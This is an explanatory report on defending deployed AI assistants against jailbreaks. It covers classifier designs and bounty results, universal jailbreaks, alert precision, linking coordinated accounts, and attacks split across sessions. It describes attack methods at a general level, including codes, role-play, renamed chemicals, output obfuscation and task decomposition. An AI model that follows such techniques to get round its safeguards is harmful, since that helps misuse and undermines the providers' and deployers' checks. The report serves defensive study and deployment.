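The improved version was usable, but its published results came from automated tests. In those tests, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on a model with no refusal training, so the 86% is not the success rate of a typical jailbreak. Across 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to rule out chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

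A separate comparison tested the prototype's layers on a sample of prompts from the bounty. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The 14% figure is low because participants had often softened their questions to get past the classifiers. Even a model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

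In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its safety classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total. The successful methods included codes, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words, all of which were already known.

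Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, which a would-be poisoner could learn only by trying the recipe. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them and patched the weakness. Both points are fair, but this was still the first universal jailbreak found against the system.

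Willison objected to the goal of the original bounty, arguing that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who gets stuck at any one of them can't finish. If each step requires a detailed answer and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting one, roughly the best participant's success rate, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

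This calculation overstates the strength of the defence because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each. It also applies only to long projects. Someone who wants one convincing phishing email needs only one answer, so Willison's objection is right for harms of that kind.

The bounty also exposed a fault in the software around the classifier. One submission looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that their software could deliver up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A deployer that connects a classifier to its own assistant could make the same mistake, so it should test the connection as well as the classifier.

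### Reading both sides of the conversation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix two weaknesses that further testing had revealed in the 2025 design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The answer looks harmless to the output classifier because the classifier isn't given the request that explains the code.

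Such disguises make the model's answers much less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, relative drops of about 34% and 56%. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the size of the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

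Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It raised computing costs by half, so they adopted a two-stage design in which a small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The small classifier can be set to flag more readily, because a false alarm there only uses some computing time and the customer never notices.

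The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of numbers inside the model at a given token, w is the list of learned weights for those numbers, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The system smooths this probability over successive tokens so that one odd word can't set it off. If the smoothed score is high enough, an external classifier also reads the exchange, and the verdict depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two make rather different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone.

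Anthropic ran this version in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe would have escalated about 550, and the system would have refused about five.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
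| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as a high-risk vulnerability here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The cost savings are large and clear. The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests because it rests on a handful of successful attacks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. However, the guarded model, the questions and the rewards also changed between some rounds.

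How much refusals fell also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is just under a third. The two-stage version without a probe refused less often than the final one.

No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. No participant found one for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty broke that version with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what the people who enter it can do under its rules, and more capable attackers may not enter.

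### Guards that a deployer can run

Few deployers could train a classifier on this scale. The simplest alternative is to prompt a general-purpose model to judge whether each message looks harmful. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a plain instruction, an instruction to reason first, and an instruction with 32 examples. Their trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of the three, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. A prompted guard is easy to set up, but a shop that adds one should expect higher running costs and some customers annoyed by mistaken refusals.

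A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can also train a probe. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges produced by human attackers, setting each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It beat the smaller of two trained classifiers and nearly matched the larger, but it flagged more harmless science questions than either classifier. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the team estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

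These error rates come from recorded attacks that were not designed to fool the probe. An attacker who could adapt to it would probably do better. The tested probe read the activity of Claude Sonnet 4, so a deployer would have to measure the error rate again on its own model and customers' messages.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Recipes for nerve agents have few innocent uses, which makes weapons a relatively easy subject for a classifier. Cybersecurity is much harder, because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. For Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

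| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
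| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some accidental blocks |

A hired penetration tester and an attacker may type exactly the same request. Only the tester has permission from the system's owner, but the text of a request can't prove that. Better training of the classifier would not solve this problem, so Anthropic also offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to organisations it has approved.

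As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, most of them in the low-risk category. An attacker who fools the classifier slightly may therefore get only material that Anthropic had little concern about releasing. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and distinguishes it from a universal jailbreak and from a narrow harmful one, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. It classed the Amazon researchers' technique as minor.

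When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the conversation can continue, because Anthropic's own apps tell the user and pass the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. This makes false alarms less disruptive for customers and a wide margin easier to tolerate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate is hard to compare with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover far more subjects. They also look for distillation, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor.

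At launch, Fable 5 handed most requests about biology and chemistry to another model. A pool shop using it in June would probably have had many questions about chlorine blocked or redirected.

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August by rewriting its constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, generating new training data and retraining. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology handovers by about 85%. Most of those false alarms therefore came from a policy that was deliberately too broad, and moving the threshold alone would have been a cruder fix. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful material, but gave no figure for missed attacks. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to a weaker model.

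Testers had little success against the cyber classifiers before launch. An unnamed outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and it complied with none, even when the tester used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. This is limited evidence that testers' skill matters more than the number of hours they spend.

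The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects. This exclusion matters to many customer-facing businesses. For example, a bank worried about customers drafting scam messages shouldn't assume that Fable's well-known safeguards apply to those messages.

### Later models from Anthropic and OpenAI

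Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber tasks. It still reported fewer false positives than for Fable 5 at launch, though more than for Opus 5, and it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Franco found Fable 5.1 easier to persuade than Fable 5, but this doesn't contradict Anthropic's results. Many of Franco's successes concerned subjects such as psychological manipulation, which a cyber classifier is not built to stop.

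Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes wider verification programmes that let organisations in those two fields apply to use Mythos. As more legitimate specialists move to Mythos, Anthropic can be stricter with everyone else.

OpenAI also combines refusal training, classifiers and later review. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and it reported that the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Some of the additional blocks must be false alarms, since OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users and lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

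OpenAI concentrated more on the model itself for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the current GPT-6.2 Astra. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal training behind that improvement also benefits deployers, whereas a retry button in ChatGPT doesn't help customers using a pool shop's assistant.

### Universal jailbreaks and what they cost to find

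Tests by outsiders are less reassuring. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Combinations of simple, public techniques were enough. They also report that a more recent universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose safeguards OpenAI had just strengthened, to help with cyberattacks.

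"Hundreds" may overstate the problem, although an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. Twenty public techniques can form 190 pairs, and if many of those pairs exploit the same gap, one fix could stop all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves say that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The finding is compatible with Fable 5's clean record against 30 public techniques, since a classifier that detects each technique on its own may miss two used together. The jailbreaks were found in only two of the four models. Layered safeguards differ widely between providers, so a deployer can't assume that results for Anthropic's classifiers apply to the model it has bought.

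The public record may make safeguards look stronger than they are. Providers grade most of the jailbreaks reported to them, and a universal jailbreak is embarrassing for the provider. Anthropic and OpenAI also bind participants in their bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks to secrecy, even about problems the company has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning to change these rules, and Barton-Cooper has had reports ignored, so they aren't neutral either. But the footnote says that experts broke the two-stage system, and outsiders would normally never hear about a result like that.

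The strongest argument for classifiers is that they make universal jailbreaks slow to find. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people who found universal jailbreaks for the older design reported spending an average of 27 hours, and the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The one high-risk vulnerability found in the final version took 30 hours and was not a universal jailbreak. That much work is enough to deter a bored or angry customer, but a criminal group could easily pay for it, and automated tools will probably reduce the hours needed.

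Searching for a jailbreak is also easy to notice. The 198,000 attempts against the final version yielded one serious vulnerability, and a provider would have many chances to close the account of a real attacker who failed that often. Closing accounts may protect the public more than blocking individual attempts does. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic sets a similar goal of making any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

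However, a jailbreak only has to be found once. Anyone who copies it from a forum can succeed on the first message without triggering a classifier, so the provider may have to rely on someone reporting it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, as of August 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, the only response was automated.

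## What an alert is worth: error rates and the statistics of linked attempts

A classifier can correctly clear 99.5% of harmless conversations and still produce mostly false alerts, because nearly all conversations with a business's assistant are harmless. Suppose a big retailer's assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a week, and 1,000 of them contain a jailbreak attempt. Its classifier catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless conversations.

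### Why most of the alerts are false

The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 attempts and misses 50. It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, or 0.5%. Only 950 of the week's 5,945 alerts are therefore true, a precision of 16%. If each alert takes two minutes to check, the retailer's staff will spend about 198 hours a week on alerts, roughly five full-time jobs, and most of that time will go to harmless conversations.

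The general formula appears in Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*:

precision = (π × c) ÷ (π × c + (1 − π) × f)

Here π is the share of conversations that contain an attack, c is the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and f is its false positive rate. For the retailer, f affects precision far more than c does. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alerts and raise precision to about 66%.

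People easily misread a false positive rate of 0.5% as a 99.5% chance that an alert is true. Security specialists call this the base-rate fallacy because it ignores the base rate, which is how common attacks are. Stefan Axelsson described the problem for computer intrusion alarms in 2000, but tests of AI detectors still tend to obscure it. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. At an attack share of 2%, one of the detectors they tested raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, despite a respectable AUROC (the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless case) of 0.879. That ratio doesn't carry over to the retailer, because hijacked agents leave different traces from jailbroken chatbots, but the retailer's attack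 share is also 20 times lower.

In practice, nobody at the retailer would know that there had been 1,000 attempts. Organisations rarely know their base rates precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends working out precision across a plausible range:

| Real attempts a week | Precision with 0.5% false positives | Precision with 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 16% |
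| 1,000 | 16% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 95% |

A tenfold fall in attacks cancels out a tenfold improvement in the false positive rate. Precision can therefore drop simply because attackers lost interest.

To estimate the base rate, the retailer has to check a random sample of all its conversations, including the unflagged ones. This is slow, because a sample of 1,000 would contain one attempt on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a less laborious approach for online content. Machine learning helps to choose the sample, a language model labels it, and people check a random part of it every day. The retailer could oversample conversations that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for that. It would also find some of the 50 missed attempts,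 which make up only about one in 20,000 unflagged conversations.

### Error rates on a business's own traffic

A retailer that buys a classifier usually gets a false positive rate measured on other people's text. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well such rates hold up for five detectors on four small open models. Four of the detectors read a model's internal activity, and the fifth reads only the text. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then tried it on prompts from real users. One leading detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. Real users' prompts scored higher than the curated ones, so the threshold was too low for them. At the highest of those rates, the retailer would get about 272,000 false alerts a week instead of the 50,000 it had planned for.

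Resetting the thresholds on real prompts mostly fixed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed more attacks. When the researchers allowed only 1% false positives, the best internal detector caught 41.6% of attacks on average across 12 types of jailbreak. With that detector, the retailer would get 416 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, a precision of 4%. A tiny change in the threshold could also greatly change the results for a single type of jailbreak. On one model, a different detector caught 11% of attacks of one type at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

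These were research detectors facing published jailbreaks, so a commercial classifier may do much better. The rate is still hard to measure, and estimates can be too high or too low. A test built from harmless questions chosen to be hard to classify, such as ones about mixing pool chemicals, will probably overstate how often ordinary customers set off an alert.

Published flag rates can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues found that the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges in real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure includes any real attacks, so it is an upper bound on the rate of false alarms in that traffic. Calculating precision would also require knowing how many of the refusals were correct.

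A second check can raise precision a great deal. MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools, uses language models to flag its assistants' bad answers, such as false facts or a mishandled student crisis. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24 of 4,002 flags were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. The team then had the judging model assess many of the answers several times and kept a flag only if every run agreed. It also chose a judging model suited to each kind of failure and rewrote the instructions to ignore borderline cases. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags were real, a precision of 48.9%.

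For the retailer, a second check that removed 90% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones would leave about 1,400 alerts, 64% of them true. It would also lose about 48 real attempts, almost doubling the number missed. MagicSchool's unanimity rule carries a further risk when used against jailbreaks, because an attacker, unlike a student's assistant, is trying to fool the judge and needs to fool only one run.

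### What an alert record contains

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security service for businesses on Azure, has unusually well-documented alerts. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists one alert for a jailbreak attempt that Prompt Shields blocked and another for an attempt that it detected but did not block. A test alert on the security blog jeffreyappel.nl gives the number of attempts, the name of the model deployment and the name of the Azure resource. The rest depends on how the deployer set things up:

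| Part of the record | Use in an investigation | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Alert type | Shows whether the message reached the model | Doesn't show whether the model refused |
| Severity | Helps to sort jailbreaks from other alerts | "Medium" for both types of jailbreak alert |
| Prompt evidence | Shows suspicious pieces of the request or answer | Included only if the deployer switches it on |
| User ID and IP address | Connect alerts from the same person | Included only if the deployer's software sends them |
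| Application name | Shows which of several assistants was involved | Also optional |

A blocked attempt gets no answer, so staff can usually count these alerts in bulk and look for the same customer's next attempt. If an attempt isn't blocked, someone needs to read the model's answer.

Microsoft gives two reasons for not blocking an attempt, and they call for different responses. One is low confidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. The other is the deployer's filter settings. If the filter is set to annotate only, every later attempt will also reach the model until someone changes the setting. The unblocked alerts therefore include some of the weakest evidence and all of the flagged attempts that could have succeeded. Sorting by severity won't separate them from the blocked alerts, and it would put them below a visit through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Microsoft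 rates such a visit "High" even though Tor has legitimate uses.

An alert doesn't establish who meant harm, either. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) points out that an innocent user who pastes text without knowing what it contains can set off the alert for instructions hidden in invisible characters.

The optional user details matter most for linking attempts, because without them an investigator may not know which customer sent a message. Microsoft warns that a request still succeeds if a developer misspells one of these field names, so the retailer might discover the gap only during an investigation. The retailer can check in advance by triggering an alert on purpose, and *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) describes a workshop with a ready-made, safe simulation for this. Even a complete set-up doesn't cover images or audio, because Microsoft scans only text.

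### When a burst is surprising

The retailer's 5,945 alerts a week come to about 35 an hour. If alerts arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number in any hour follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k alerts, when the average is λ, is:

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

The standard deviation is the square root of λ, or about 6, so most hours would have between 23 and 47 alerts. An hour with 55 or more would happen by chance about once a month, and an hour with 70 or more about once in 600 years. These odds depend on both assumptions, which don't hold for real customers.

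The alert rate varies over the day because people shop more in the evening. If the retailer normally gets 70 alerts an hour at 8 p.m., then 70 at that hour is ordinary. If it normally gets seven at 4 a.m., then 25 at that hour would be even less likely than 70 in an average hour. A simple alarm would ignore those 25 alerts because they are below the weekly average. The retailer should compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks. It should also look at alerts per conversation, since a sale that doubles the traffic will roughly double the false alerts.

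Alerts also don't arrive independently, because someone who fails once often tries again. If everyone who sets off an alert sets off four within the hour, the standard deviation doubles to about 12, and 70 alerts is only about three standard deviations above the average. Counting accounts instead of alerts removes most of this problem, but it doesn't help when hundreds of separate customers come to the assistant on the same evening because of a viral post.

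The number of subjects the retailer tracks also matters. If it tracks 20 separately and each has a chance burst about once a month, it should expect four or five such bursts a week.

Some bursts of alerts occur without an attack. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to a judging model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and staff spent significant time establishing that the assistants had not become less accurate. A classifier update could cause a similarly sudden change in the retailer's alerts. Software can detect such changes automatically, but it can't identify their cause. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that, in tests on four safety classifiers, alarms followed 91.5% of real changes in traffic and occurred in 5.6% of control runs where nothing had changed.

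A quiet week doesn't rule out a campaign, because a group that spread 100 alerts over seven days would add an average of less than one an hour.

### Signals that link attempts

Staff can judge whether a group of accounts belongs together by looking for signals that are common in campaigns but rare among unconnected copiers. A signal's likelihood ratio is its frequency in campaigns divided by its frequency in groups of copiers. For example, if half of all campaigns used one payment card for several accounts, and only one in 100 groups of copiers did, a shared card would have a likelihood ratio of 50.

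The table ranks seven signals, strongest first, by how well they distinguish a campaign from a copied technique. The ranking is based on what else could explain each signal, not on measured frequencies.

| Signal | How a campaign produces it | How unconnected people produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment details | One group pays for several accounts | Families and companies share cards |
| Resumption after a ban | A new account continues a banned account's unfinished task | One banned customer opens another account |
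| Systematic variation of one prompt | Each account tries a different version, with few repeats | Several people use the same public tool |
| Shared network | Members work from one place or rent the same servers | Offices, universities and mobile networks share addresses |
| Timing | Accounts start, pause and stop together | A viral post brings people at the same time |
| Account age | The group opens a batch of accounts beforehand | A viral post brings new customers |
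| Near-identical wording | Members share a script | Everyone who copies a post has the same script |

Payment comes first partly because it is harder for attackers to vary. A group can open endless free accounts, but getting a separate working card for each one takes money or crime. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes from an evaluation with 91 tasks that effective protection must either have an independent way to link accounts, or make both identities and retries costly. However, many visitors to a retailer's assistant never buy anything, so there may be no card to compare.

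When a new account picks up where a banned one left off, that is good evidence that one actor controls both, but the actor may be a single stubborn customer. It suggests a group only when several accounts return together or divide the unfinished work among themselves. The retailer can recognize the resumed work only if it still has the banned account's logs.

Wording comes last because a group that wants answers from an assistant gains little by asking the same thing twice. Researchers who look for coordinated accounts on social media rely on it heavily, since a group that wants to spread a message has to repeat it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, which looks for fake reviews by combining synchronised posting with similar language. *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that language models have made it easy to avoid surface signals such as many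 accounts posting the same content at once. A campaign can have a model reword every message, which hobbyists who paste a script from a forum have no reason to do.

Similar wording still helps staff find groups of requests worth a closer look. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that attackers reuse variants of an attack across accounts, so software that groups similar requests can put the variants together. Staff then need other signals to decide what kind of group they have found.

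### Telling copying from coordination

Suppose the retailer finds 40 accounts that used the same role-play script in one evening. A practical test is to set aside everything a public post could explain and see whether anything still connects the accounts.

Staff should first search for the script online. If somebody posted it at 6 p.m. and the attempts began at 6:20, the post probably explains both the wording and the timing. It can't explain any accounts that were using the script two days earlier, and one of those may belong to the person who wrote it.

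The questions inside the script are more informative than the script. People who copy the script from a post tend to repeat the post's example or ask whatever comes to mind, so their questions are either the same or unrelated. A campaign's questions are more likely to fit together, with each account asking about a different part of one task.

Information that passes between accounts is even stronger evidence of coordination. If the assistant invents a product name while answering one customer, and a second customer asks about that product an hour later, the two probably shared the answer privately, unless someone has posted a screenshot.

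The retailer can learn more by blocking the script. Most people who copied it from a post will give up or look for another one, but a group with an unfinished task has a reason to come back with a different method, perhaps from new accounts.

Both explanations can be true at once, since an organised group can also use a public script and hide among the hobbyists using it. Staff should therefore apply the test to smaller groups within the 40 accounts. For example, 35 accounts might share only the script, while the other five also share a payment card.

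### Combining the signals

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the evidence. The odds that a group of accounts is a campaign equal the odds before looking at the signals, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each signal:

final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

As an illustration, suppose that one in 100 of the suspicious groups the retailer has investigated turned out to be a campaign, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that the likelihood ratios are 5 for similar wording, 10 for timing and 50 for a shared card.

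| Evidence | Odds of a campaign | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None of the signals | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Wording and timing | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| Wording, timing and payment | 2,500 to 99 | 96% |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, both among campaigns and among other groups. A viral post breaks this condition because it makes strangers use the same words at the same time. If the wording adds nothing once staff know about the timing, they should count only the timing ratio of 10, which gives a probability of 9%. If the post fully explains both the wording and the timing, neither signal is evidence of a campaign and the probability returns to about 1%. A shared card would then raise it to 34%, which is enough to justify further investigation but not to treat all 40 customers as criminals.

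The same rule explains the low precision of the retailer's alerts. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.005, or 190, which makes it much stronger evidence than a shared card. But the prior odds that a conversation is a real attempt are 1 to 999, so the probability after an alert is only 16%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds the same limit in predictions of violent reoffending in the United States. A risk score with a likelihood ratio of 4.3 gives an 18% probability of reoffending when the base rate is 5%, and 8% when it is 2%.

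Few businesses could justify the numbers that go into this calculation. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the same three signals would give a probability of 71% instead of 96%. To learn that only one group of copiers in 100 shares a card, the retailer would need hundreds of past groups whose explanation it knew. The calculation is more useful for showing which signal the conclusion depends on most. Here that is the payment card, so staff should check the card match carefully before they act on it.

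### False links and shared networks

The more details the retailer compares, the more accidental matches it will find. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models this with another Poisson distribution. If the retailer compares k details and each has a probability p of matching by chance, two unconnected people will have kp matches on average.

Suppose the retailer compares accounts on 20 details, such as browser, language and time of day, and two unrelated accounts have a 2% chance of matching on each. They then have a 6% chance of at least two matches and a 0.8% chance of at least three. If the retailer's 5,945 alerts all came from different accounts, comparing every account with every other would produce about 17.7 million pairs, about 140,000 of which would have three or more matches by chance. Requiring five matches would cut that to about 1,100, but it would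 also miss more of the real links, especially if the attackers vary their details.

Real details aren't independent either. Two colleagues in the same office who hear about a jailbreak at lunch may try it on the retailer's assistant at the same time, from the same IP address, with the same browser and the same script. All four signals match because the two work together and heard about the jailbreak at the same lunch. The retailer can guard against this by checking how many ordinary customers use the address. The match is useful evidence of a link if the retailer has seen only those two accounts there in six months, but almost worthless if it has seen 3,000.

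A shared payment card can also mislead, because a company card may cover a whole department and a parent may pay for three teenagers. But an exact card match is still much less likely to occur by chance than a browser match, so it should count for more.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to count afterwards. Anthropic (2025) reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. The ratio of about one appeal for every 20 bans isn't an error rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and some rightly banned ones do.

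### Privacy limits on linking

A business that links accounts has to collect details about many customers to find a few attackers, and most of the people it examines will be innocent. In the European Union, the GDPR data protection law requires businesses to have a legal basis for using personal data in this way and to use no more of it than they need for that purpose.

Microsoft tells deployers to send an internal ID for each user and to keep sensitive personal information out of that field. But the sample code in Journey of the Geek's *Defender for AI and User Context* fills the field with what looks like an employee's email address. An arbitrary ID would link the same person's alerts equally well and would reveal less if the security logs leaked.

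Payment details can work the same way. Staff can check whether two accounts used the same card without seeing its number by comparing tokens, the stand-in codes that many payment companies supply. The retailer could also start with the tokens, dates and alert types, and let an investigator read conversations only when those suggest a link.

The choice about prompt evidence is harder. According to Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services*, the deployer can decide whether alerts include suspicious parts of customers' messages. Leaving them out means fewer employees see private messages, but employees also can't compare the questions inside a script, so they may have to treat people who copied the script and a coordinated campaign alike.

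## Experiments on attacks spread over many messages, sessions or accounts

Suppose a newspaper offers a prize for its weekly crossword and tells its assistant not to solve it. A reader who pastes in the whole grid gets a refusal. Another reader starts a new conversation for each clue, asking for a five-letter French river in one and a word meaning "stubborn" in the next. The assistant answers because many other people ask such questions, and the reader fills in the grid.

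A better classifier for single messages wouldn't solve this, because no single message breaks the rule. A classifier strict enough to block the river question would also block geography homework. The newspaper could detect the attempt only by comparing the reader's questions with one another and with the grid. If the reader keeps to one conversation, the assistant's safeguards can check all the questions together. If the reader spreads them over several conversations, the newspaper needs stored history, and if the reader uses several accounts, it also needs a way to link them.

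### How much splitting helps an attacker

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much splitting helps with harmful tasks. Their simulated attacker has a weak model with no safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The attacker's gain is called misuse uplift:

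uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

The test needed questions that weak models get wrong and guarded models refuse. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones. They dropped those on which capable models disagreed about the answer, those that Claude would answer, and those that weak models usually got right. Fifty biology questions remained. These are some of the success rates:

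| Strong model | Direct question | Best ordinary jailbreak | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the biggest difference against GPT-5, which was the best at refusing. Splitting was no better than an ordinary jailbreak against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and worse against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reduced accuracy on harmless questions that a model would answer directly, so the gain comes from avoiding refusals. The last column overstates the uplift, because a weak model gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

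Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models on two practical tasks, assembling a phishing kit and making an incendiary device. They gave each model the same parts of the request in three ways. The average success rate was 18.7% when the parts came in a single message, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% in separate sessions. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not meaningfully easier to exploit when the parts were sent separately.

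An attempt counted as a success if it got half the points on a checklist, and the scoring was rough. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a login page in the phishing test, but the judging model gave about a fifth of its attempts credit for a page without "demo" labels. The upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Remembering what one user has asked

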